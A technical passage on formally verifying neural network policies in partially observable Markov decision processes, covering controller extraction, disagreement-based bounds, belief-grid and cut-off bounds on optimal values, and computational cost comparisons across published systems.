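Extraction is a form of imitation learning, in which a learner copies an expert from recorded behaviour, and researchers in that field have studied how errors accumulate. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, give the standard bound for a deterministic expert. Up to a constant factor, the learner's loss of expected reward is at most

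$$R \cdot H \cdot L,$$

where $R$ is the largest possible total reward, $H$ is the number of steps in a run, and $L$ is the average share of steps at which the learner would choose a different action from the expert. For a probability, $R$ is 1. A controller that differs from its network at one step in a thousand could therefore lose up to about 0.6 over runs of 600 steps. If the errors were independent of each other, about 45 per cent of the runs would contain at least one. The bound cannot be improved in general, even for problems with three states, because a single wrong action can lead to situations that the expert never visits and the learner has never seen.

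Foster and colleagues also show that the number of recorded runs a learner needs can be independent of the length of the runs if it minimises the logarithmic loss, the cross-entropy that the Gumbel-softmax network uses. This requires a limit on the total reward and a suitable limit on the complexity of the policies the learner can choose from. In their experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, the learner's shortfall did not grow with the length of the run.

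However, their main analysis assumes that the learner can represent the expert's policy. A three-node controller can't represent a network whose behaviour depends on more memory than three nodes can hold. The theory also concerns how much data a learner needs on average, whereas a user who already has a controller and a network wants to know how much those two differ.

### A bound from counting disagreements

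The share of whole runs that contain a disagreement gives a direct answer. The following derivation uses coupling, a standard technique in probability theory for comparing two random processes by letting them share their random numbers. The test has four steps:

1. Start a run of the network in the model, and start the controller in its initial node.
2. Give both policies the same observation, and use the same random number to draw an action from each.
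3. If the actions differ, record a disagreement and stop the run.
4. If they agree, draw the next state and observation from the model, let each policy update its own memory, and return to step 2 until the run ends.

For the derivation, imagine that after a disagreement each policy continues in its own copy of the model. Let $D$ be the event that a run contains a disagreement, and let $E$ be any event that a run either satisfies or not, such as reaching the goal. Without a disagreement, both policies produce the same run, so $E$ occurs for both or for neither. These runs contribute equally to the two probabilities and cancel out:

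$$P_{\text{network}}(E) - P_{\text{controller}}(E) = \Pr(E_{\text{network}} \cap D) - \Pr(E_{\text{controller}} \cap D).$$

Both terms on the right lie between 0 and $\Pr(D)$, so

$$\left|P_{\text{network}}(E) - P_{\text{controller}}(E)\right| \leq \Pr(D).$$

The shared random number matters when the policies randomise. Suppose both choose "left" or "right" with probability 0.5. With separate random numbers, their actions would differ half the time, even though the policies are identical. With a shared number, both go left if it is below 0.5 and right otherwise, so they always agree. If the network chose "left" with probability 0.6 and the controller with 0.5, their actions would differ only when the shared number fell between 0.5 and 0.6, which is one time in ten. With more than two actions, the draw should make the actions differ with the lowest possible probability, which is $\frac{1}{2}\sum_a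 |\mu(a)-\nu(a)|$, where $\mu$ and $\nu$ are the two action distributions.

Suppose 3,000 independent, complete runs contain no disagreement. If $\Pr(D)$ were $p$, this would happen with probability $(1-p)^{3000}$, which falls below 0.05 once $p$ exceeds about 0.001. So $\Pr(D)$ is below about 0.001 with 95 per cent confidence. If the controller's computed value is 0.81, the network's value is then at least about 0.809 with the same confidence, which meets the requirement of "at least 0.8".

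Estimating the network's value directly from the same number of runs is much less precise. The two-sided Hoeffding bound, which holds for any probability, gives a margin of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2 \times 3000}} \approx 0.025$$

on either side of the estimate. A margin of 0.001 would take about 1.8 million runs. Counting disagreements is more efficient because the model checker has already computed the controller's value exactly, so the simulation only has to show that the difference is small. The same 3,000 runs also cover every event at once, including properties that nobody had thought of when running the test, whereas a direct estimate applies to one property.

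The advantage disappears as disagreements become more common. With 30 disagreements in 3,000 runs, the upper limit on $\Pr(D)$ rises to about 0.014, and the network's value could be as low as 0.796, which is too low to establish the requirement. Above about 60 disagreements, the limit exceeds 0.025, and direct simulation gives a narrower margin for a single property.

The bound is useless in the altered corridor. The controller always turns at the third step and the network always goes, so every run contains a disagreement, $\Pr(D) = 1$, and the bound only guarantees that the two probabilities differ by at most 1. A single run of the test still shows that the controller is not a faithful copy, but direct simulation is needed to find out how bad the network is. A high rate of disagreement also does not prove that the values differ. For example, if a robot can pass a pillar on either side,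 a network that always chose the left and a controller that always chose the right would disagree in every run, even if both always arrived safely.

### Conditions for using the bound

The test supports a claim about the network only under certain conditions:

- The runs have to be complete. If a simulation stops after 600 steps, a disagreement could still occur at step 700. Counting every unfinished run as a disagreement keeps the bound valid. A patrol that should continue for ever has no complete runs, so the test can cover only a fixed number of its steps.
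- The runs have to be new. Recordings that served to extract or select the controller will tend to show too few disagreements. Repeating the test on successive controllers until one passes also weakens the stated confidence.
- The tested network has to be the one in use, including the way it selects actions. A network that draws its actions at random is a different policy from one that always takes the most probable action, even with the same weights. The same applies to removing illegal actions.
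- The simulated model has to be the one that the model checker used. The result then holds for the network on this model and, like the controller's guarantee, depends on the model being accurate.

The difference in expected reward is at most $\Pr(D)$ times the range of possible total rewards. This bound therefore gives no limit for costs that can grow indefinitely, such as the energy used by a robot that may never reach its dock.

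The required precision can also be impractical to achieve. If a crash may occur at most once in a million runs, a bound of 0.001 is a thousand times too loose, and reaching $10^{-6}$ would take about three million runs without a disagreement. Such requirements concern rare situations, where extraction also tends to be least accurate. For example, the Breakout network failed to restart after clearing a wall.

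### Deploying the controller

The simplest solution is to run the system with the controller instead of the network. The guarantee then applies to the policy in use, and any difference from the network affects only how well that policy performs. In the altered corridor, using the controller raises the probability of success from 0.162 to 0.81.

This fits how both main groups of researchers define their task. Carr and colleagues look for any finite-memory policy that satisfies a given property, so a controller that satisfies the property solves the problem even if it copies the network poorly. Hudák and colleagues use the network to find a good controller in models too large for other methods.

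It also allows us to take advantage of the randomness of extraction. Carr and colleagues used the first controller they extracted from each network but suggest that extracting several could give better results. Choosing the best of them doesn't weaken the guarantee, because the model checker computes each value exactly. Choosing the best of several networks by simulation is less safe, because the highest score may be partly due to luck.

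The deployed program has to follow the extracted table exactly, including its random choices. Replacing a random choice with the most probable action creates a new controller that needs its own check. For the best two-cell controller in the corridor, this change would reduce the probability of success from 0.225 to 0.

A complete table can be large, with about 474,000 rows for three nodes and the 158,000 observations of evade. Instead of storing the table, the system can run the Gumbel-softmax network with a single node as its memory at each step, drawing the next node at random. The network computes each row when it is needed and, apart from rounding, behaves exactly like the verified controller.

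The controller usually achieves a slightly lower value than the network, and it can't respond to anything outside its list of observations. A network that works from camera images may cope with an unfamiliar scene, whereas the controller needs another program to translate each image into one of the model's observations. The controller's guarantee covers mistakes in this translation only if the model includes them with the right probabilities.

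Some users will want to keep the original network, for instance because it continues to learn after deployment. They can still use the disagreement test, but they have to repeat it after every change to the weights, since the earlier runs came from a different policy.

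## Comparing the controller with the best achievable result

A model checker can prove that a controller succeeds with probability 0.81 without establishing whether another policy could reach 0.95. No algorithm can compute the best achievable value for every POMDP, so the practical alternative is to find an upper bound that no policy can exceed and a lower bound that some known policy achieves. The upper bound comes from discretising the belief space and does not use the network or its hidden state.

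### The POMDP as a process over beliefs

An agent that tracks its belief always knows exactly what that belief is. The belief can therefore serve as the state of a new, fully observed process, the belief MDP. Taking action $a$ in belief $b$ produces observation $z$ with probability $\Pr(z \mid a,b)$, and Bayes' rule then gives the next belief, $b^{a,z}$. The highest achievable probability of reaching the goal from $b$ satisfies

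$$V^*(b) = \max_{a \in A} \sum_{z \in Z} \Pr(z \mid a,b)\, V^*(b^{a,z}),$$

with $V^* = 1$ at the goal. For expected rewards, each action's sum also includes its immediate reward, averaged over the belief. As Norman, Parker and Zou (2017), in *Verification and Control of Partially Observable Probabilistic Systems*, state, the optimal values of the belief MDP and the original POMDP are equal.

In the corridor example, a belief consists of three probabilities, one for each of the identical cells. The robot starts with the belief (1, 0, 0). After one "go" its belief is (0.1, 0.9, 0), and after a second it is (0.01, 0.18, 0.81). The equation is easy to write down for each of these beliefs, but most models have infinitely many reachable beliefs.

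### Why interpolation gives an upper bound

For a fixed policy $\sigma$, let $V^\sigma(s)$ be its value when the process starts in state $s$. Its value from a belief $b$ is $\sum_s b(s)\,V^\sigma(s)$, because the true state is $s$ with probability $b(s)$ and the policy's actions depend on the state only through the observations. This value is linear in $b$. At each belief, $V^*$ is the highest of these linear functions over all policies, so it is convex, meaning that its graph between any two beliefs never rises above the straight line joining the graph's points at those beliefs.

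Now suppose that $b$ is a weighted average of other beliefs $g_1,\dots,g_k$, with weights $\lambda_i$ that add up to 1. Convexity gives

$$V^*(b) \leq \sum_{i=1}^{k} \lambda_i\, V^*(g_i).$$

The right-hand side is the value the agent would have if someone drew one of the $g_i$ with probability $\lambda_i$ and told the agent which one applied. Extra information can't make an optimal agent worse off, so this value is at least as high as the true one.

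The upper bound then takes four steps:

1. Choose a resolution $M$ and list the beliefs whose probabilities are all multiples of $1/M$. These are the grid points.
2. For each grid point, action and possible observation, compute the next belief.
3. Write that belief as a weighted average of the grid points around it.
4. Treat the weights as transition probabilities. This gives a finite MDP whose states are the grid points, and a standard algorithm solves it.

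Each interpolation can only raise the value, so the result at the starting belief is an upper bound on what any policy can achieve. When the aim is to minimise a cost, the optimal value is concave instead of convex, and the same procedure gives a lower bound.

The corridor shows the size of the error. With $M = 2$ there are six grid points, and five of them matter:

- At (0, 0, 1), turning succeeds, so the value is 1.
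- At (0, ½, ½), turning succeeds half the time. Going is slightly worse, so the value is 0.5.
- At (0, 1, 0), going leads to (0, 0.1, 0.9), which is 0.8 of (0, 0, 1) plus 0.2 of (0, ½, ½). The value is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9.
- At (½, ½, 0), going leads to (0.05, 0.5, 0.45), which is 0.9 of (0, ½, ½) plus 0.1 of (½, ½, 0) itself. The value $v$ satisfies $v = 0.45 + 0.1v$, so it is 0.5. The true value is 0.45.
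- At the start, (1, 0, 0), going leads to (0.1, 0.9, 0), which is 0.8 of (0, 1, 0) plus 0.2 of (½, ½, 0). The value is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82.

No policy can therefore succeed with probability above 0.82, and the four-cell controller, at 0.81, is within 0.01 of the best.

With $M = 1$, the grid contains only the three beliefs in which the robot is certain of its position, so interpolation assumes that the robot learns its position after every move. The bound is 1, the value for a robot that can see where it is. With $M = 10$, the belief (0.1, 0.9, 0) is a grid point. The next belief, (0.01, 0.18, 0.81), is not, but the best action at all the grid points around it is to turn, and the value of turning is the probability of being in the third cell. Interpolation is therefore exact there, and the bound falls to 0.81. This proves that the four-cell controller is optimal among all policies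 that rely on observations, including those with unlimited memory.

### How many points a grid needs

A grid point distributes $M$ equal units of probability over $n$ states, so the number of points is

$$\binom{M+n-1}{n-1}.$$

At $M = 10$ this gives 1,001 points for 5 states, 92,378 for 10 and 20,030,010 for 20. If each state has a fixed observation, a belief only mixes states that share an observation, so $n$ is the number of states with a given observation and the total is the sum over all observations. A model with thousands of states can therefore have a smaller grid than a much smaller model with less informative observations. In a 4 × 4 grid world whose 15 non-target cells look identical, Norman and colleagues needed 3,061 points at $M = 4$ and 319,771 at $M = 8$, including one for the target.

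For a fixed number $n$ of look-alike states, the number of grid points is a polynomial in $M$ of degree $n-1$, not exponential in $M$ as the paper describes it. With 15 such states, doubling a large $M$ still multiplies the number of points by up to about 16,000.

### Lower bounds from actual policies

The value of any policy is a lower bound on the best achievable value, and for a verified controller the model checker has already computed this bound. One can look for a better bound by combining a known policy with a limited exploration of the belief MDP.

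Bork, Katoen and Quatmann (2022), in *Under-Approximating Expected Total Rewards in POMDPs*, do this with cut-offs. Their algorithm starts from the initial belief and explores its successors until it reaches a size limit. At each belief $b$ where it stops, it assumes that the agent switches to a fixed policy $\sigma$ and collects

$$\sum_{s \in S} b(s)\,V^\sigma(s).$$

Computing this sum takes little computation because it uses only one number per state. The explored part is a finite MDP, and a policy can achieve its optimal value by acting optimally within the explored part and then following $\sigma$. In the corridor, exploring two moves and then switching to "always turn" gives 0.01 × 0 + 0.18 × 0 + 0.81 × 1 = 0.81, which matches the upper bound.

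The quality of the bound depends on $\sigma$. In their experiments, Bork and colleagues used a memoryless policy derived from the fully observed model, but they mention policies found by machine learning as another option. An extracted controller suits this role well because the model checker has already computed its value from every pair of model state and memory node. Each node can therefore serve as $\sigma$, and the algorithm can choose the best node at each cut-off. The combined policy is never worse than the controller alone if the explored part includes the controller's own first moves. It is also a finite controller, so it can replace the original.

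Cut-offs work less well where the beliefs approach a limit without ever reaching it. Bork and colleagues give an example with two states, $s_0$ and $s_1$, that the agent cannot tell apart. One action moves the agent from $s_0$ to $s_1$ with probability ½, and another collects a reward of 1, but only from $s_1$. After $n$ attempts to move, the agent is in $s_1$ with probability $1-(1/2)^n$. Policies can achieve values arbitrarily close to 1, but none attains it, and each further attempt produces a new belief to explore.

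Belief clipping replaces such a belief $b$ with a nearby belief $\tilde b$ from a finite set. Ordinary interpolation would not do, since for a convex function it errs on the wrong side. Clipping instead removes some probability $\delta(s)$ from each state and rescales the rest, so that

$$b(s) = \delta(s) + (1-\Delta)\,\tilde b(s), \qquad \Delta = \sum_{s \in S} \delta(s).$$

With probability $1-\Delta$, the agent can expect the value of $\tilde b$. For the removed part, the method assumes the worst value $L(s)$ that any policy could produce from $s$, even one that sees the state. This gives

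$$V^*(b) \geq (1-\Delta)\,V^*(\tilde b) + \sum_{s \in S} \delta(s)\,L(s).$$

In the two-state example, removing the ¼ on $s_0$ turns the belief (¼, ¾) into (0, 1). Since $L(s_0) = 0$ and the value at (0, 1) is 1, the bound is ¾. For a given $\tilde b$, the smallest possible $\Delta$ is 1 minus the lowest ratio $b(s)/\tilde b(s)$ over states where $\tilde b(s) > 0$. Bork and colleagues choose among the candidates with a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Solving one such program for every clipped belief makes the method much slower than plain cut-offs.

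Bork and colleagues added cut-offs and clipping to Storm and compared the results with upper bounds from belief grids. The lower bounds were mostly within 10 per cent of the upper ones. On one drone benchmark, cut-offs alone showed that some policy succeeds with probability at least 0.86, and the grid showed that no policy exceeds 0.97. On a refuelling problem the two bounds were 0.67 and 0.69. They conclude that clipping generally has no advantage over cut-offs, but there are exceptions. On a rock-sampling benchmark where the aim was to minimise a cost, cut-offs found a policy with a cost of 38, and clipping reduced this to about 20, which matched the lower bound.

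### Closing the gap from both sides

Norman and colleagues obtain both bounds from a single grid. After solving the grid MDP, they build a finite-memory policy by stepping through the beliefs and choosing the best action at each one according to the grid values. They then compute the policy's exact value from the induced Markov chain. If the gap between the bounds is too wide, they increase $M$ and repeat the calculation.

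One of their examples is a maze in which a robot sees only the walls around it and tries to reach a target in as few moves as possible. In the original maze, with 11 locations, a grid of 19 points is enough to show that the best expected number of moves is 4.3. A robot that could see its location would need 3.9. Adding three locations makes the problem harder:

| Resolution $M$ | Grid points | Lower bound on expected moves | Moves needed by the policy found |
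|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 34 | 4.3846 | infinite |
| 3 | 74 | 4.8718 | 5.3077 |
| 4 | 150 | 4.8846 | 5.3077 |
| 5 | 283 | 5.0708 | 5.3077 |
| 6 | 501 | 5.3077 | 5.3077 |

The infinite value at $M = 2$ means that the policy sometimes never reaches the target. The method finds an optimal policy at $M = 3$, but proving it optimal requires a grid nearly seven times as large. A wide gap can therefore come from a poor bound rather than a poor policy. Norman and colleagues also warn that making the grid finer by raising $M$ by one can make the bounds worse.

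### What the convergence results assume

The grid bounds come with no advance estimate of their error. Norman and colleagues cite an asymptotic guarantee for non-negative, finite total rewards and extend it to reachability by giving a single reward of 1 at the target. But this extension can't hold in every POMDP for the highest probability of reaching a target. The best probability of reaching the target within $k$ steps is computable and rises to the true optimum as $k$ grows. If the grid's upper bounds always fell to that optimum, computing both until they nearly met would approximate it to any accuracy, which is known to be impossible in general. The bounds may still meet in a particular model, as they do in the corridor.

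With discounting, the position is better. Saldi, Yüksel and Linder (2019), in *Asymptotic Optimality of Finite Model Approximations for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes*, study a related method that replaces each belief with a nearby representative and solves the resulting finite model. They prove that the policies obtained this way approach the optimal cost as the discretisation becomes finer. Their theorem covers continuous states and observations too, and it assumes the following:

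- The cost of a step is bounded and continuous, and a discount factor below 1 applies to later costs.
- The set of actions is compact, which roughly means closed and bounded.
- Small changes in the state or action cause only small changes in the transition probabilities, and the observation probabilities vary continuously with the state in a stronger sense. Alternatively, the transition probabilities satisfy the stronger condition and the observations need none.
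- The state does not drift off to infinity too quickly.

A POMDP with finite sets of states, actions and observations satisfies every condition on this list except possibly discounting. This exception matters because verification uses undiscounted properties.

The theorem also gives no rate of convergence. For finite models, Saldi and colleagues use the same kind of grid as above and show that no single probability in a belief differs from that of the nearest grid point by more than $\frac{1}{M}(1-\frac{1}{n})$, or 0.09 for $M = n = 10$. They cannot turn this into a bound on the loss of value without stronger continuity conditions on the belief process, which they expect to be quite restrictive.

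### How much a verified controller could still gain

If the upper bound is $U$ and the controller's value is $J$, no policy can improve on the controller by more than $U - J$. In the corridor with $M = 2$, this difference is 0.01. The bound can also prove that a requirement is unachievable. If the corridor requirement were "at least 0.85", the bound from the six-point grid would show that no policy meets it, so adding nodes or retraining the network could not help. The general problem is undecidable, so such a proof is not always available, but it is worth trying to find one before a long series of repairs.

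A crude upper bound is sometimes enough to show that a controller is close to optimal. Since a probability cannot exceed 1, a controller that succeeds with probability 0.98 can improve by at most 0.02. The value of the fully observed model is another upper bound. It is easy to compute but can be far too optimistic when the controller has little information about the state.

Published comparisons mostly use other solvers' results instead of proven bounds. Carr and colleagues compare their controllers with PRISM-POMDP, Norman and colleagues' version of PRISM. The table shows the problems small enough for both methods. The numbers in the first column give the grid's side length, and the last column is for controllers whose training included the state of the task's automaton. Higher values are better.

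| Task | PRISM-POMDP | Extracted controller | Extracted, with automaton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding obstacles, 3 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Avoiding obstacles, 4 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Delivery (negative steps), 4 | −6.00 | −6.04 | −6.01 |
| Delivery (negative steps), 5 | −8.00 | −8.13 | −8.04 |
| Slippery patrol, 4 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Slippery patrol, 5 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

Carr and colleagues claim results within 2 per cent of the optimum. Without the automaton, only three of these six controllers come that close to PRISM-POMDP's results, and the one for the smaller slippery patrol falls 11 per cent short. The loss is larger on RockSample[5,5], a 5 × 5 grid with five rocks, where their controller earns 15.00 and a conventional solver earns 19.23. Their training data lacked rock checks, which probably explains part of this loss.

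For expected rewards, Carr and colleagues also compare against SolvePOMDP, a point-based solver. They chose it partly because it supports undiscounted rewards, while most point-based solvers target discounted rewards or a fixed number of steps. Point-based solvers keep a finite set of beliefs and, for each belief, a list of one policy's value in each state. They repeatedly improve these lists and, at any belief, use the policy whose list gives the highest average. The agent can achieve the values in every list, so the results are lower bounds, as with cut-offs.

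Comparing the controller with another solver's policy gives only a lower bound on how far it falls short of the optimum, because that policy may itself be suboptimal. PRISM-POMDP ran out of memory on the larger problems, so it produced no policy for comparison there. The obstacle controller for a 10 × 10 grid succeeds with probability 0.85, and the published results do not show whether any controller could do better, or by how much.

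Hudák and colleagues compare Lexpop with SAYNT, a solver that combines belief exploration with a direct search for small controllers. Lexpop does better on the pursuit game evade-n17, where its three-node controllers succeed with probability 0.84, compared with 0.58 for SAYNT's. On rocks-16, SAYNT's controllers do better, scoring −36.91 to Lexpop's −48.70.

On rocks-16, the networks themselves scored about −48.17, so extraction accounts for only about 0.5 of Lexpop's 11.8 gap to SAYNT. The rest was already present after training. More memory nodes would bring the controller closer to the network but leave it far behind SAYNT, so it would be better to improve the training or use SAYNT's controller. On evade-n17, Lexpop is the better choice of the two, but without an upper bound we can't tell how far 0.84 is from the best achievable value.

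### Bounds that cover the network without extraction

A bound that holds for all observation-based policies also holds for the network, so it can be enough to establish that the network meets a requirement, without any extraction. To check a limit on the probability of something bad, one maximises that probability over all policies and compares the upper bound with the limit. To check a requirement such as "reach the goal with probability at least 0.8", one minimises the probability of success over all policies, and the lower bound must be at least 0.8.

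It makes sense to start with the fully observed model, because its calculation doesn't involve beliefs. If no policy that sees the state can violate the limit, no policy with less information can either. The belief grid is useful when the system is safe only because some information is hidden. Norman and colleagues analyse a protocol for exchanging information in which the sender picks a secret number between 1 and $K$, and a dishonest recipient tries to obtain the information while remaining able to deny receiving it. A recipient who could see the number would always succeed. For $K = 4$, the grid bounds show that a recipient who can't see it, including a network trained to cheat, succeeds with probability at most 0.25.

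For $K = 8$, the lower bound on the risk is 0.13 at both $M = 4$ and $M = 16$, while the upper bound falls from 0.38 to 0.18. The finer grid, with about a million points, is therefore enough to prove that the risk is below 0.2, but the coarser one is not. In another case study, a group of diners tries to find out whether one of them has paid the bill without revealing who it was. With five diners, up to 36 states look alike, and the grid gives only the trivial upper bound of 1 on the probability of guessing the payer.

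In these examples, the policy belongs to an attacker, and the system's design limits what any attacker can do. Few control tasks have such limits. In the corridor, a robot that turns immediately always crashes, so the method proves nothing about the network.

If such a bound settles whether the requirement holds, the guarantee does not depend on the network's weights, so it still applies after retraining or even a change of architecture. It requires only that the model is accurate, that the network receives no information beyond the model's observations, and that it chooses among the model's actions. The bound might not apply to a network that also reads an extra sensor, because that network could act on information missing from the model's observations.

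## What the method costs as models grow

If no general bound settles the requirement, the user has to train a network, extract a controller, build the induced Markov chain and solve its equations. Each repair round repeats these stages, so with $R$ rounds the total time is

$$T = \sum_{r=1}^{R}\left(T_{\text{train},r} + T_{\text{extract},r} + T_{\text{build},r} + T_{\text{solve},r}\right).$$

Training takes most of the time on small models, while building and solving the chain can dominate on large ones.

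### What drives each stage

The computation needed for training depends mainly on the number of simulated steps. The imitation method of Carr and colleagues also has to solve the fully observed model first, which takes more computation as the number of model states grows. For their largest models, they avoided this step by training on data from a smaller grid.

Extraction requires recorded runs and, for most methods, a second round of training. Computing the controller's table then takes one network evaluation for each node-observation pair, or $|N| \cdot |Z|$ evaluations.

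The chain has at most $|S| \cdot |Q| \cdot |N|$ states, where $|Q|$ is the number of automaton states (1 if the property needs no automaton). The number of observations doesn't appear in this product, although it increases if the model has to store the latest observation in its state. The number of transitions is at most

$$|S| \cdot |Q| \cdot |N| \cdot b \cdot m,$$

where $b$ is the largest number of ways a step can continue in the model, counting each action and next state separately, and $m$ is the number of possible next nodes for each. With a deterministic memory update, $m = 1$. With a random update, $m$ can be as large as $|N|$, and the number of transitions then grows with the square of the number of nodes.

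Each sweep of value iteration goes through every transition once. The number of sweeps depends on how many steps runs take to end, so a small chain with long runs can take longer to solve than a large chain with short runs.

### The earlier record

In their 2021 experiments, Carr and colleagues used a 2.3 GHz machine with 12 GB of memory and a time limit of 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours. On the 5 × 5 obstacle task, which they call Navigation(5), the whole procedure took 312 seconds. Training took 66 per cent of this time, extracting the controller and implementing it in the model took 26 per cent, and checking the finished chain took 0.7 per cent. The low figure for checking is slightly misleading because the implementation time includes building the chain.

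The times for larger grids show how the balance shifts:

| Grid side | Reported states | Time (s) | Time with automaton (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,088 | 160 | 178 |
| 5 | 2,725 | 312 | 451 |
| 10 | 49,060 | 2,561 | 3,210 |
| 20 | 798,040 | 8,173 | 10,574 |
| 30 | 4,045,840 | 61,350 | over the limit |
| 40 | not given | over the limit | over the limit |

The training data for grids of side 20 and above came from a 10 × 10 grid. The number of states grew sixteenfold between sides 10 and 20 while the time grew only threefold, but between sides 20 and 30 the states grew fivefold and the time more than sevenfold. Carr and colleagues attribute the failure at side 40 mainly to the time needed to create and verify the chain. Even if the time had grown only in proportion to the model's size, the side-40 grid would have taken about 194,000 seconds, nearly twice the limit.

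Each of these times covers ten repair rounds. The run at side 30 took 17 hours, about 1.7 hours per round, so a user who stopped at the first success could finish much sooner.

For the delivery and patrol tasks, which need an automaton, Carr and colleagues report that computation time increases by about 150 per cent. The increases in their results range from 11 to 132 per cent and average 44 per cent, so they may have meant an increase *to* about 150 per cent.

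Conventional solvers are often much faster on small problems. A point-based solver took 0.43 seconds on the smallest RockSample problem, while training and extraction took 114. On the largest, with 12,545 states and eight rocks, the solver took 20,458 seconds and the extraction method 2,146, but the solver's policy earned a higher reward, at least 21.46 against 19.53. PRISM-POMDP took 1,035 seconds on the 4 × 4 obstacle task and ran out of memory on the 5 × 5 one. Its belief grids grow quickly with the number of look-alike states.

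### Chains with more states than expected

The hand-designed controllers that Carr and colleagues tested in 2019 show most clearly that the chain grows linearly with the number of nodes. On the 4 × 4 obstacle task, the reported chains had 13,373 states with two nodes, 26,741 with four and 53,477 with eight, which fits $6{,}684\,k + 5$ exactly, where $k$ is the number of nodes. The chains for the 5 × 5 and 10 × 10 grids grow by 16,676 and 237,524 states per node, with the same constant of 5.

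The growth is linear, as expected, but the totals are larger than expected. With 1,088 states and two nodes there should be at most 2,176 pairs, about a sixth of the reported number. The encoding must therefore add intermediate states, perhaps by treating the choice of action and the memory update as separate steps. Neither the 2019 paper nor the 2021 paper explains these extra states. The 1,088 states are also more than the 256 given by the formula Carr and colleagues use elsewhere, $c^4$ for a grid of side $c$. The same formula gives 810,000 states for the problem described as having "4 million states".

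A memory budget based only on the number of pairs can therefore be several times too low. It is safer to build the chain for two small controllers, read the number of states from the model checker and extrapolate linearly.

Running times grew more slowly than the chains. On the 4 × 4 grid, going from two nodes to eight quadrupled the size of the chain but raised the time only from 47 to 85 seconds. On the 10 × 10 grid, the time rose from 1,185 to 1,805 seconds. The 2021 results list 1,489 seconds for eight nodes on the 10 × 10 grid. The 2019 results list the same time for four nodes, so one of the two tables probably contains a copying error.

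### Half a million states in half an hour

Lexpop, the more recent system, handles models of similar size in much less time. Among the single-model benchmarks of Hudák and colleagues, one model has the most states, at 520,000, and another has the most observations, at 158,000. On a laptop processor with 32 GB of memory, training took about 23 minutes and extraction took between 2 and 8 minutes.

Hudák and colleagues trained every network for 4,000 iterations, regardless of model size. Each iteration ran 256 parallel simulators for 32 steps, so training took about 33 million simulated steps per network. Most networks came close to their final performance within the first 1,000 iterations, so shorter training would often be enough. Training needed fast simulation, and Storm was too slow, so they used it only to read the model and wrote their own program to run many simulations at once.

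They give no absolute times for checking the controllers, but they found it took up to six times longer with Alergia's controllers than with the Gumbel-softmax ones. Alergia's largest controllers had 20 nodes on average, 6.7 times as many as the three-node Gumbel-softmax controllers. Checking time would increase by roughly this factor if it grew linearly with the number of nodes, but they don't say which benchmark the sixfold increase came from.

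Repeated rounds are also faster in Lexpop. When Hudák and colleagues trained one policy for a set of models, they kept the network between rounds and trained it for only 25 to 150 more iterations before the next extraction. They also sped up later extractions by reusing the imitating network from the Gumbel-softmax method.

Lexpop's half hour is not directly comparable with the 8,173 seconds that Carr and colleagues needed on the 20 × 20 grid. The tasks and computers were different, the longer time covers ten rounds instead of one, and Hudák and colleagues could not run the older system to compare the two.

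### Does the cost grow exponentially with the hidden state?

Marzari and Marchesini object that such methods discretise the hidden state in a way that scales exponentially with its dimension, which restricts them to small networks. They say this when discussing related work and don't test it, since their experiments include no extracted controllers.

The objection is correct for a regular grid over the hidden state. Cutting one unit's range into four cells, as in the corridor example, gives four nodes, but doing the same for 32 units gives $4^{32}$, or about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$. For a quantised bottleneck, the number of possible codes grows exponentially with the width of the bottleneck, which the user chooses separately from the size of the hidden state.

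The chain contains only the nodes that the controller uses, which can be few. For Atari networks with 32 hidden units, Koul and colleagues compared bottlenecks of 64 and 128 units. Doubling the width squares the number of possible codes, but the number of visited codes stayed between 373 and 383 in Pong and fell from about 1,890 to between 1,583 and 1,729 in Breakout. No game produced more than 2,621 visited codes. Width mattered more in their tests on binary strings, where going from 8 to 16 units increased the number of visited codes at most about fivefold, while possible codes grew by a factor of 6,561.

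These counts come from recorded runs, and the Atari games were deterministic. An exact extraction from a bottleneck in a random environment could still produce a very large chain.

K-means++ and the Gumbel-softmax network avoid this risk because the user sets the maximum number of nodes. The largest network that Marzari and Marchesini tested had 32 recurrent units. Hudák and colleagues also used networks with 32 recurrent units, and their three-node controllers gave chains with at most three times as many states as the model. A larger hidden state would not have changed that limit.

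A small controller can still lose information. Suppose a network uses each of its 32 units to remember the answer to a separate yes-or-no question, and all the answers affect its later actions. An exact copy would need $2^{32}$ nodes, or about 4.3 billion. In this worst case, the size of an exact copy grows exponentially with the number of units, and a controller with far fewer nodes would be a poor copy of the network. The small losses on the single-model benchmarks suggest that those tasks are far from the worst case, but limiting the number of nodes did reduce performance on avoid-large.

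### A worked budget

An invented example model has 100,000 states, 2,000 observations and five actions, each with three possible next states, so a step can continue in at most 15 ways. Each stored transition takes 16 bytes, eight for its probability and eight for the index of the next state. Suppose the computer processes 100 million transitions per second and value iteration needs 1,000 sweeps. The speed and the number of sweeps are guesses, which a user should replace with measurements.

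| | 3 nodes | 10 nodes | 100 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network evaluations for the controller's table | 6,000 | 20,000 | 200,000 |
| Pairs of model state and node | 300,000 | 1 million | 10 million |
| **Deterministic memory update** | | | |
| Transitions | 4.5 million | 15 million | 150 million |
| Storage | 72 MB | 240 MB | 2.4 GB |
| Solving time | 45 seconds | 2.5 minutes | 25 minutes |
| **Random memory update** | | | |
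| Transitions | 13.5 million | 150 million | 15 billion |
| Storage | 216 MB | 2.4 GB | 240 GB |
| Solving time | 2.3 minutes | 25 minutes | 42 hours |

The chain sizes are upper limits for an encoding without intermediate states, since some pairs may be unreachable. A three-state automaton, such as the one for the patrol formula, could triple the transitions, storage and solving time. Interval iteration roughly doubles the solving time because it computes two sets of values.

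One of Hudák and colleagues' benchmarks is of similar size, with 117,000 states and 3,700 observations, so their 23 minutes for training and about 5 minutes for extraction are reasonable estimates here. Excluding the time to build the chain, one round with three nodes takes about half an hour with either kind of update. With ten nodes, it takes 31 minutes with deterministic updates and 53 with random ones.

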